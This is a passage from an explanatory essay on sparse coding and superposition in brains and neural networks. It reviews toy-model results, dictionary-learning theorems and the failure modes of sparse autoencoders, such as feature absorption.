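If learning makes the code sparser, responses should become sparser as an animal gains visual experience. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, tested this by showing films to 15 ferrets, at ages from about eye opening to adulthood. Lifetime sparseness and two measures of population sparseness fell with age, and the neurons' responses became more dependent on each other.

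Berkes and colleagues also compared rats when awake and under anaesthesia. A sparse coding network needs its units to suppress each other, as φ₁ suppressed φ₂ in the example of overlapping patterns. Anaesthesia disrupts connections within the cortex but leaves most of the input from the eyes intact. If the cortex uses such a code, anaesthesia should therefore make its responses less sparse. Weakening the corresponding connections in a simulated network had this effect, but in the rats, responses became sparser as the anaesthesia deepened.

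The rat experiment is weaker evidence than the ferret one. It involved only three animals and 39 recorded units, most of which combined spikes from several neurons. Anaesthesia also reduced background activity, which could account for some of the increase in the Treves–Rolls index, because removing a constant background raises the index even if the neurons' selectivity stays the same.

In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese respond to the ferret result. They trained the same simulated network from two starting points. Its activity became less sparse during learning when it began with high firing thresholds and strong inhibition, and sparser when it began with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. The patterns it learned matched recordings from monkeys about equally well in both cases.

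They got the same two results from Olshausen and Field's original program by changing only the size of the initial random patterns. Small patterns need large coefficients to reproduce an image, and the penalty on large coefficients switches off units that contribute little. As the patterns grow, the coefficients can be smaller, so more units can be active without a large penalty. Sparseness can therefore fall while the algorithm learns a sparse code.

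This reply removes the contradiction with the ferret data, but it also means an increase in sparseness would not have been strong evidence for sparse coding. Zylberberg and DeWeese concede that the growing dependence between neurons conflicts with the idea that the cortex reduces redundancy, and that the effects of anaesthesia may also be a problem.

Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, question whether sparse codes have these advantages. Their main objection is that sparse codes generalize less well. For example, a network with one unit per temperature must learn separately what to do at 20.1 °C and at 20.4 °C. They also argue that inhibitory neurons and silent synapses (connections that currently transmit nothing) can provide fast learning and a large memory without very sparse activity.

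Graham answers critics of sparse coding by arguing that sparseness is one of several goals of the brain, and that the brain may not fully optimize it. This is plausible, since neurons would never fire if saving energy were the only goal. But it makes the theory harder to test, because one of the other goals could always explain a recording of moderately dense activity.

Different parts of a brain may also need different codes. *Sparse and dense coding of natural stimuli by distinct midbrain neuron subpopulations* (Vonderschen and Chacron, 2011) reports both kinds of code in weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. The statistics of the natural stimuli therefore did not determine whether the fish's code was sparse.

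### Which arguments apply to artificial networks?

The energy argument doesn't apply to an ordinary transformer. A standard chip normally does the same work to multiply by zero as by any other number, so r is about 1 in the formula above, and the best fraction of active units is 50%. The usual training loss doesn't penalize energy use either. Graham acknowledges that transformers are not designed to be sparse and sees more promise in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Engineers impose this sparsity to save computation. It determines which weights the model uses for a token, but the activation vectors that pass between layers can still be dense.

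Graham also argues that learning from natural inputs almost inevitably produces sparse representations, even when nobody optimizes for them. His evidence is that early convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, learned filters like those found by sparse coding. This supports his view for the first stages of vision models, but it is weak evidence about the middle layers of a language model.

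The advantage for local learning rules mostly disappears as well. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how each weight affects the loss given all the other weights. A transformer can therefore learn codes that would be hard for a brain to learn from local information. Overlapping memories could still be a problem, since a network that stores many facts in the same weights may confuse them.

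Easier readout is still useful, because each part of a transformer reads activation vectors through weighted sums. But a weighted sum can read a dense variable as well as a sparse one if the variable has its own direction. A layer with 512 dimensions could represent 512 dense variables along directions at right angles, and weighted sums could read each one without error. Sparseness becomes important when there are more variables than dimensions, because their directions then overlap and variables that are active at the same time interfere.

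A network may also create sparse features, such as one for "*the* in physics", because they are useful for a computation. It could create them from a dense variable, such as position in a text, by using a separate feature for a particular range of positions. A sparse dictionary might then correctly recover the network's features even though the underlying variable was dense.

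## How networks may store sparse variables

Suppose a layer with 512 dimensions stores 10,000 features along random directions. Almost any two of these directions are nearly at right angles. Their squared overlap averages 1/512, so a typical overlap is about 0.04. If a later layer reads one feature by measuring the activation vector along that feature's direction, every other feature active at strength 1 adds a positive or negative error of about 0.04. With 5 such features, the combined error is typically about 0.1. With 100, it is about 0.44, which could easily be mistaken for a weakly active feature.

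The error depends on how many features are active, not on how many the layer stores. A layer can therefore hold far more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once. This shows that such storage is possible, but not that training produces it or that the stored features are the variables of the natural world.

### A network with too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues designed their toy model to find out when training produces this kind of storage. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature, which stands for the activations of an imagined larger network where every feature has its own neuron. The toy network compresses this list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs the original:

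h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures h along each of these directions, so the network stores and reads features along the same directions. The constants in b shift the results, and ReLU replaces negative ones with zero. The hidden layer is narrower than the input, whereas a sparse autoencoder's hidden layer is wider than its input.

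Training minimizes the average of

loss = I₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + I₂(x₂ − x₂′)² + …

Each weight I is the importance of a feature. The weights imitate real networks, in which some features improve the predictions much more than others.

In one experiment, the network had to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

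In the pentagon, the ReLU and the constants can remove interference between features. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours get a reading of 0.31 and the other two features get −0.81. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. A negative constant can cancel the positive ones, but it also lowers the reading of the active feature.

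Larger networks, with 20 features in 5 dimensions or 80 in 20, behaved similarly. As the features became sparser, the less important ones were the first to share dimensions, and eventually all of them did.

### Feature benefit and interference

Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than its m dimensions, however sparse the features are. It keeps the m most important ones, much as principal component analysis would. Elhage and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between feature benefit, the error the network avoids by storing a feature, and interference, the error that overlapping directions cause.

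In the linear network, a single active feature causes errors in the outputs of all the features it overlaps with, so interference is as frequent as the features. If every feature becomes ten times rarer, the benefit and the interference both fall to a tenth, and the best arrangement stays the same.

The ReLU changes this by removing negative errors. Two features that point in opposite directions then interfere only when both are active. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the benefit of storing them is proportional to p and the interference is proportional to p². Making the features rarer therefore reduces the interference faster than the benefit.

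### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two features and a one-dimensional hidden layer, is simple enough to work out by hand. The following calculation is not from *Toy Models of Superposition*, but it uses the same network and the same kind of data. The two features are independent and equally important. Each is active with probability p, and when active, its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

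One option is to store the features as +1 and −1, with b = 0. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If the features have strengths 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two strengths. The smaller of two uniform values has probability density 2(1 − s), so the average of its square is

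∫ s² · 2(1 − s) ds = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6

There are two such errors, and both features are active with probability p². The average loss is therefore

p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

The other option is to give the whole dimension to one feature and output a constant for the other. The best constant is the dropped feature's mean, p/2, and the loss is its variance:

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

Superposition has the lower loss when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which means when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

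| Probability of being active | Loss with both stored | Loss with one dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.1042 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.0975 |

Superposition is better here even when the features aren't very sparse, and at p = 0.01 it is better by a factor of about 100. If the second feature is less important than the first, it has to be sparser to be worth storing. At p = 0.4, it must be at least 40% as important as the first, but at p = 0.1 about 6% is enough.

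The exact threshold depends on details of the model. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze a version in which each feature is either 0 or 1. If the network outputs zero for a dropped feature, superposition is better below p = 1/2. If it outputs the mean, which is the better guess, the threshold falls to 1/3.

In their version, a weighted sum without a ReLU can account for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the share approaches 100% as p falls. A researcher testing for these features with a linear probe (a weighted sum trained to predict a property from activation vectors) could therefore underestimate how well the network can recover them.

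### The phase change

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, ten for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The results fell into three regions. In one, the network ignored the second feature; in another, it gave that feature the whole dimension; and in the third, it stored both features in opposite directions. The boundaries between the regions were fairly sharp, and Elhage and colleagues compare the change to a phase change in physics, such as ice melting.

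The calculation above has a boundary of this kind at p = 4/7, where the two arrangements have equal loss. One stores the second feature as −1 and the other does not store it at all, so the better arrangement switches abruptly even though p changes smoothly.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly for networks without the constants b and found another solution, which he calls "confused features". When both features are important and not very sparse, the network stores them in the same direction, and each output is roughly the average of the two. With equally important features and weights of 1/√2, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the network drops one feature and guesses its mean. McGrath also found that some of the transitions are gradual.

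Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI replicated the basic results. The Redwood group found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so the positions of the boundaries probably don't carry over to language models. The general tradeoff between benefit and interference is more likely to carry over.

### Features that occur together, or never do

The toy calculations above assume that features are independent. If two features instead always occur together at the same strength, McGrath's "confused" arrangement reproduces both exactly, because the average of two equal numbers is that number. One dimension is then enough for both features, even if they are active all the time.

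Features that never occur together can also share a dimension. If half of all sentences are in the past tense and the other half in the present tense, a network can store "past" as +1 and "present" as −1 without error. Each feature is active half the time, so neither is sparse. A list of features might well include both, though one could object that tense is a single variable with two values.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies less extreme correlations in small autoencoders. When features are correlated, the network can arrange them so that interference strengthens the signal instead of only adding noise. The features then form circles and clusters of related meanings, similar to those researchers have observed in real language models. The toy model with independent features does not explain these structures.

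This weakens the argument of Cunningham and colleagues, who start from superposition and infer that features must be sparse. Sparsity makes overlapping directions useful, but so do certain correlations between features. If a network has more features than dimensions, its features are sparse, correlated in a way that limits the errors, or both.

### Storing features and computing with them

A real network also has to compute new features from the stored ones. Elhage and colleagues studied this by training networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. A separate circuit for one absolute value takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons can form only 20 such circuits. When the features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron was used for a single feature. When they were active 0.1% of the time, every neuron was used for many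 features, and the network approximated more than 20 absolute values.

Computing with features seems to need more space than storing them, though. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem by Adler and Shavit about features that are either on or off, with only a few on at once. The number of such features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. But if a network of fixed depth must be able to compute any chosen list of pairwise conditions, such as "both A and B are present", the length of the list can grow only about as fast as m²/log m, which is faster than m but far slower than exponential.

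It is also uncertain how readily training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the training target had accidentally mixed the features, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network without the mixing. With squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, the network spread each feature over five to seven shared neurons. The loss function can therefore determine whether superposition appears, and language models are trained with a different loss from either of these.

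### What the toy model takes for granted

The experimenters chose the sparsity in these experiments and justified it with the same section of Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper that Bricken and colleagues later cited for the sparse-variable hypothesis. The toy model is therefore not independent evidence that natural variables are sparse.

Some of Elhage and colleagues' observations don't depend on that citation. In Inception v1, later layers have a larger share of polysemantic neurons than earlier ones. Their model would predict this if later layers represent rarer things, such as a floppy ear, which is rarer in photographs than an edge. Neurons early in language models are also very polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues suggest that these neurons separate the meanings of a word such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and each meaning would be a rare feature.

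These observations fit the model, but they would be more convincing if someone had measured how often the features in each layer are active. Elhage and colleagues list estimating these frequencies in real networks as an open problem. Later layers might have more mixed neurons for some other reason.

A better argument is that language models can answer questions about people who are barely famous, including several of the paper's authors, who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. To do this, a model must store something about each person, which is good evidence that networks learn about some very sparse variables. It doesn't show that the person has a direction in the activation space of any particular layer, since the information could be stored in the weights and affect the activations only as a combination of more common features, such as "researcher" and a first name.

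### Do trained networks recover the world's variables?

The toy network receives the features as input and only has to reproduce them, whereas a real network receives pixels or tokens and has to discover any variables behind them. The second premise is that real networks do represent the latent variables of the world, and that these variables stay sparse inside the network.

Klindt and colleagues (2025) support this premise with a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024). Suppose a function g turns latent variables z into images, a network f turns each image into an activation vector, and a linear classifier uses that vector to assign the image to a category. According to the theorem, if training finds the best possible f and classifier, the combined function from z to the activation vector is linear. The network has then undone the complicated process that produced the image, even though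 it learned only from category labels.

In a linear representation, each variable would have a direction, though every neuron could respond to a mixture of all the variables. A variable that was usually zero in the world would contribute nothing to most activation vectors. If the theorem applied to language models, it would establish most of the second premise and half of the third.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding, however. Training must reach the global minimum of the loss, and the data must come from a particular model in which they fall into clusters. Every variable must also help with classification, so the theorem guarantees nothing about those that don't. It covers only the layer that feeds the classifier, whereas researchers often train dictionaries on earlier layers.

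Klindt and colleagues point out two further gaps, the most serious ones here. The theorem assumes that the latent variables lie on a sphere, where they are dense, meaning that typically all of them are non-zero. It also requires the activation vector to have as many dimensions as there are latent variables. This excludes superposition, which is supposed to make sparse dictionaries necessary. The theorem therefore shows that a network can learn the variables of an idealized world, but not that it does so when the variables are sparse and outnumber the dimensions.

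They also give an example with real networks. They generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, and ran them through a vision transformer. The activation vectors for the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector for the third. In ten such examples, the sum was clearly more similar to the vector for the combined picture than the two separate vectors were to each other, while adding the pixels did not have this effect.

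The similarity measure depends only on the angle between two vectors, so it gives the same result for a sum as for an average. If the network averaged the two objects' vectors, each would be half as strong in a picture of both objects as in a picture of one, whereas the additive model predicts that each would keep its full strength.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge a problem with exact addition. "A blue triangle and a red square" would have the same sum as "a red triangle and a blue square", because both contain the same four properties. A network that can tell these pictures apart must represent something more, perhaps features such as "blue triangle". Such a feature would be even sparser than "blue" or "triangle". It would exist because the network needs it, whether or not it counts as one of the variables of the world.

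### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons are the usual evidence that networks store features as overlapping directions, but they can arise in other ways. In Bricken and colleagues' example with four kinds of text, the single neuron does better by responding to both A and B, although the network doesn't distinguish the two kinds or store them as separate directions.

This result depends on the loss. Language models are trained on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the loss were instead the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, a neuron for A alone would give a loss of 0 on A and 2/3 on the other three kinds, or 0.5 on average. A neuron for A and B would give 1/2 on every kind, so its average loss would be the same. Elhage and colleagues trained their toy networks on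 squared error, so one of the reasons for mixing features in a language model does not apply to those networks.

Neurons can also be polysemantic because the features, though at right angles to each other, don't line up with the neurons. If two features lie at 45° to the axes of a two-neuron layer, both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes separates the features without any loss. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Two features can start out on the same neuron because of the random initial weights, and a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there.

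For these reasons, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features rather than by neurons' responses. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover each feature's value to a chosen accuracy. The single neuron for A and B fails the second condition, and the rotated features fail the first. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

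### Tests on language models

Some of the most direct evidence from language models concerns scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls in a regular way as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) modified the toy model so that some features are much more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with an extra training term that pushes the lengths of the feature directions towards 0 or 1.

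With little superposition, the network stored only the most common features, and the loss came from the ones it left out. The rate at which the loss fell with width then depended on the distribution of feature frequencies. With strong superposition, the network stored all the features, and the loss came mainly from overlaps between them. Squared overlaps average about 1/m in a network of width m, and the loss was also proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. The loss fell faster than this if a few features were far more common than the rest.

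Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature whose direction is the token's row in the language-model head, the matrix that turns the last activation vector into a score for every possible next token. The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly proportional to 1/m. After they subtracted a constant for the unpredictability of language itself, the loss was proportional to 1/m^0.91 (± 0.04 in the exponent). Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

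The overlaps are weak evidence of anything the models learned. The rows for over 50,000 tokens can't all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions, so they must overlap unless most are close to zero. Random rows would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The measurement does show that the models give nearly every token a direction, instead of storing only the most common ones.

The exponent is more interesting, because superposition could have failed to predict it. But Liu and colleagues mention other theories that also lead to a loss proportional to 1/m, though under different conditions. Wider models also usually have more layers, which should reduce the loss separately. Liu and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the contribution of the extra layers scales similarly. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism behind the scaling laws has not yet been established.

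Even if superposition explains the exponent, we can infer little from it about how sparse the features are. In the toy model, doubling the average number of active features roughly doubled the loss but left the exponent unchanged. Liu and colleagues could only test this for fairly sparse data, with at most about 7 of 1,000 features active on average. Tokens are also sparse by definition, since only one can come next. Sparsity is therefore least in doubt at the language-model head, and the result doesn't necessarily extend to latent variables such as the subject of a text.

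*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the idea from network width to training time, but only in a toy model.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, offer another kind of test. If feature directions overlap, an attacker can slightly activate many features that all interfere with the same output, and the small errors add up. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, attacked small classifiers trained on synthetic data. All 1,000 attacks failed when the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. When the researchers narrowed the layer before the output in vision transformers, the successful attacks matched the overlaps between class directions more closely.

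The evidence is causal in the small classifiers, because changing the width changed the outcome. In the vision transformers it is only correlational, and the features are again the outputs of the last layer, which are known in advance.

Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition, because many of their neurons can stay switched off without using any computation, so there is less to gain from sharing them. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. Testing it in language models would be useful.

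Showing that a middle layer stores more features than it has dimensions would be difficult, because nobody has a list of its features as they do for tokens and classes. Researchers first have to find the features and measure how much their directions overlap. The main tool for finding them is a sparse dictionary, which relies on the assumption that few features are active at once. For these layers, the evidence for the third premise therefore depends partly on the fourth, that a search for a sparse code recovers the directions the network uses.

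## When a sparse dictionary recovers the true variables

If the first three premises hold, a layer stores sparse features as directions and has more features than dimensions. A researcher who records the layer's activation vectors still has to find the directions and work out how strongly each one is present on each input. The second task is easier, so we first assume that the researcher already knows the directions.

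### Recovery with known directions

On the flat map with east, north and northeast as directions, you can use someone's final position to work out which way and how far they walked, provided they used only one direction. Two coordinates are enough to work out three strengths because you know that two of them are zero.

This fails if the person may use two of the directions. Suppose they finish two steps east and one north of where they started. They could have taken two steps east and one north, one east and 1.41 northeast, or 2.83 northeast and one south.

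Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies this problem of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Two codes with k active directions each can give the same vector only if their difference gives zero, and that difference involves at most 2k directions. The code is therefore unique if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Hillar and Sommer (2011) call this the spark condition in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* On the map, any two directions are independent but all three are not, so recovery works for k = 1 and fails for k = 2. In 512 dimensions, almost any choice of directions satisfies the condition up to k = 256.

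A unique code can still be impossible to find in practice. There are about 5 × 10³⁴ ways to choose 12 directions out of 4,096, so nobody can try them all. The usual alternative is an L1 search, which looks for the code with the smallest total activation that reproduces the vector. With n dimensions and m directions, it finds the right code for many kinds of random directions if

n ≥ C k log(m/k)

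where C is a constant. The number of directions matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. With 20 active features, k log(m/k) is 124 for 10,000 features and 216 for a million, so a hundred times as many features need fewer than twice as many dimensions.

### The coherence guarantee

A network's directions are probably not random. Another guarantee holds for any set of directions, and it depends only on their coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two of them. An L1 search is certain to find the right code if the number of active units is less than

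½(1 + 1/μ)

To see why the code is unique in this case, suppose a weighted sum of s directions is zero, with every weight nonzero. The direction with the largest weight must be canceled by the other s − 1. Each of those has a weight no larger than the largest and overlaps with that direction by at most μ, so they can cancel it only if (s − 1)μ is at least 1, which means s is at least 1 + 1/μ. Subtracting two different codes for the same vector gives such a sum, so the codes need at least 1 + 1/μ active units between them, and they can't both have fewer than half that number.

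The guarantee is weak for large dictionaries. However cleverly one arranges 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((4096 − 512) / (512 × 4095)) ≈ 0.041

This makes ½(1 + 1/μ) at most 12.6, so the guarantee covers no more than 12 active units. The guarantee is weaker for random directions. Among the more than 8 million pairs, the largest overlap is typically about 0.23, so the guarantee covers only two active units.

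But this is a worst-case bound, determined by the two directions that overlap most. Most codes don't involve that pair, and the small errors from other pairs partly cancel. For random directions, we can calculate where an L1 search typically begins to fail, which in this example is at about 100 active units. The GPT-2 dictionary that Ayonrinde and colleagues examined has 25,000 units in 768 dimensions and an L0 of 65. The guarantee covers at most 14 active units there, while the limit for random directions is again roughly 100.

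Real dictionaries probably fall somewhere in between. Related features often have similar directions, which makes them harder to tell apart than features with random directions. The calculation also assumes that the vector is exactly the sum of the active features.

### When the directions are unknown too

If the directions are also unknown, their order and scale always remain ambiguous. Doubling a direction's length and halving its strength produces the same data, and so does listing the directions in a different order. Researchers therefore call a dictionary unique if every other solution differs from it only in order and scale.

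Points scattered over the floor and two walls that meet in the corner of a room illustrate how data can determine the directions. Three directions run along the edges from the corner, and each point is a combination of two of them. Enough points reveal the three surfaces, and the directions are the lines where those surfaces meet. If all the points were on the floor, they would not determine the directions, because any two different directions along the floor would describe them equally well.

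Hillar and Sommer proved a general version. Suppose that every vector is an exact sum of at most k out of m directions, and that the directions satisfy the spark condition. Suppose also that for every set of k directions, the data include k + 1 vectors that combine them with random strengths. Then, with probability 1, any list of m directions that reproduces all the vectors with at most k active matches the original list, apart from order and scale. This extends a 2006 theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, which also required the competing list to satisfy the spark condition.

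The corner example shows why the theorem uses k + 1 vectors. Any two points lie on some flat surface through the corner, so finding two points on one surface is not evidence that the same two directions produced them. A third point on that surface would be a coincidence unless the same two directions produced all three.

The number of vectors that is sufficient in the theorem grows extremely fast with k. With 4,096 directions, it is about 25 million for k = 2 and about 6 × 10³⁵ for k = 12, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. Fewer vectors may be enough, and experiments often succeed with far fewer.

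The other conditions matter more. The dictionary must have the right number of directions and reproduce every vector exactly, and no input may have more than k active features. Every combination of features must also occur, but many natural variables don't meet this condition. For example, no picture shows a dog without showing an animal.

The theorem also doesn't give a method for finding the dictionary, and a learning algorithm could get stuck at a wrong one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a more encouraging result by Wu and Yu about L1 searches. Data can identify the true dictionary locally, meaning among similar dictionaries, when the number of active units is at most a constant times 1/μ². As the overlaps shrink, this limit grows much faster than the 1/μ limit in the coherence guarantee.

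Hillar and Sommer also describe a test in which researchers reduced 16×16-pixel patches of real images to half as many numbers, each a random mixture of the patch's pixels. Sparse coding of these mixtures gave patterns that looked like noise. But when the researchers correlated the coefficients with the original patches, they found the same kind of localized stripes as Olshausen and Field. So a sparse search can recover the same code from scrambled, incomplete measurements. But the test only compares one sparse code with another, so it doesn't show that either matches the causes of the images.

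### The limits of a one-step encoder

These theorems are about the best code that any search could find, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't search. Its encoder computes each activation from a single weighted sum and a threshold. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder can't be exact for every sparse code if there are more features than dimensions, and calls the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.

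A version of their argument uses two features, A and B, which can be active separately or together. When only B is active, A's unit must stay off, so its score must be zero or negative. If that score is −0.2, then A's unit gives 0.8 instead of 1 when both features are active at strength 1. For the unit to be right in both cases, its score when only B is active must be exactly zero, so the weights that detect A must be at right angles to B's direction. They must also be at right angles to every other feature's direction. With 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the other 4,095 normally span the whole space, so all the weights would have to be zero. Adding a constant to the score doesn't help, because it would make A's strength wrong when A is active alone.

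This is another worst-case result. It shows that a one-step encoder can't recover the exact strengths for every code, but it may still come close on most. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) makes a similar point: a sparse autoencoder approximates sparse coding, and matches it exactly only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by matching its learned units to the true features and averaging the correlations between their strengths. Sparse coding, which runs a separate search for each input, scored more than 10% higher than the sparse autoencoder. When they gave the methods the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer did nearly 10% better than the standard one, and a search did best.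 So at least part of the sparse autoencoder's error came from its encoder rather than from wrong directions in its dictionary.

Their results on GPT-2 are harder to interpret. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 units on one layer, and the language model GPT-4o wrote explanations of 500 units from each. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each explanation to predict which examples would activate the unit. The median F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the standard autoencoder and sparse coding. If better inference explained the higher score, sparse coding should have scored well too. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they hadn't trained sparse coding well enough, and say that the hidden layer's advantage needs further investigation.

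### When the sparsest code is the wrong one

Even with a perfect encoder, the sparsity penalty can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a general feature is active on 10% of tokens and a specific feature is active on 2%, only when the general one is also active. Both have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. A dictionary with the true directions averages 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 active units per token.

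We can instead make the specific unit's direction the sum of the two, and let the general unit be active only when the specific one is not. The dictionary still reproduces every vector exactly, but the average number of active units falls to 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The L1 penalty also falls. If directions must have length 1, the specific unit needs a strength of 1.41, so the average total activation is about 0.108 instead of 0.12.

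In the "*the* in physics" example, the penalty favoured a wrong unit only if the dictionary had a spare unit. Here the dictionary has exactly two units for two features, and the loss still favours merging them.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption because the specific unit absorbs the general feature's direction. They tested it with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four units. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, still on 5% of inputs, the autoencoder merged those two as in the calculation above and recovered the other two correctly.

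The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because the specific feature never occurs without the general one. The pair "animal" and "dog" describes the same data as the pair "animal other than a dog" and "dog, which is an animal". Finding out which pair the network uses requires other evidence, such as whether a later layer reads the general direction for both dogs and other animals.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary, the merged unit alone could no longer reproduce both features exactly, so the general unit stayed weakly active as a correction. Its activation was 0.22 when both true strengths were 1, and the unit switched off completely when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. Some absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time.

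Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using spelling, where the right answer is always known. They examined published sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2B. One had a unit that seemed to mean "starts with S" and detected such tokens with an F1 score of 0.81. This unit was inactive on "short", where a unit for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" unit's direction had an overlap of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe had found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main unit's overlap. But the "short" unit was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

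They then tested whether the model used this contribution. Switching off the "short" unit strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but switching off the unit had no significant effect once they had removed the probe's direction from it. This is good evidence that the unit carried the spelling information, because they changed the unit and observed the model's answer.

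Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They counted a case only if all the main units for the letter were inactive and one other unit had a much larger effect than the rest. They chose the cutoffs by inspecting the data. The rule misses partial absorption and cases with several absorbing units, so the true rate is probably higher.

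### The wrong number of active units

Sparsity can cause errors even when features aren't nested. Suppose two features at right angles are each active alone on 15% of inputs and together on 10%, always at strength 1. The dictionary has two units but may use only one per input. With the true directions, it misses one feature whenever both are active, so the average squared error is 0.10. Suppose instead that one unit points along two parts of the first feature and one part of the second, while the other unit stays on the second feature. The squared error is then 0.2 whenever the first feature is active, alone or with the second. This happens on 25% of inputs, so the average is 0.05, half the error with the true directions.

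Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this happens more generally when the limit on active units is below the true number. They also show that the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training that starts at the true dictionary moves away from it.

Their first experiment used five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each was active 40% of the time, so two were active on average (a true L0 of 2), and the first was correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started another autoencoder from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, the units for the other four features each took on part of the first. When the correlations were negative, the units took on a negative part of it. In a language model, a unit for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature. When the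 features were uncorrelated, no mixing occurred.

The next experiment used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18 it still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5 every unit was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 5, this wrong dictionary had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the true dictionary (4.88).

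This undermines the common practice of comparing autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the method with the lowest error at each L0. Below an L0 of 11, a wrong dictionary would have lower error than the true one. Researchers could make the same mistake if they accept the fourth premise because a sparse dictionary reconstructs activation vectors well.

Starting training with too few active units can also cause lasting errors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at an L0 of 20 and gradually reduced it to 11, the autoencoder still learned the right features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many units stayed wrong.

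### Larger tests with known features

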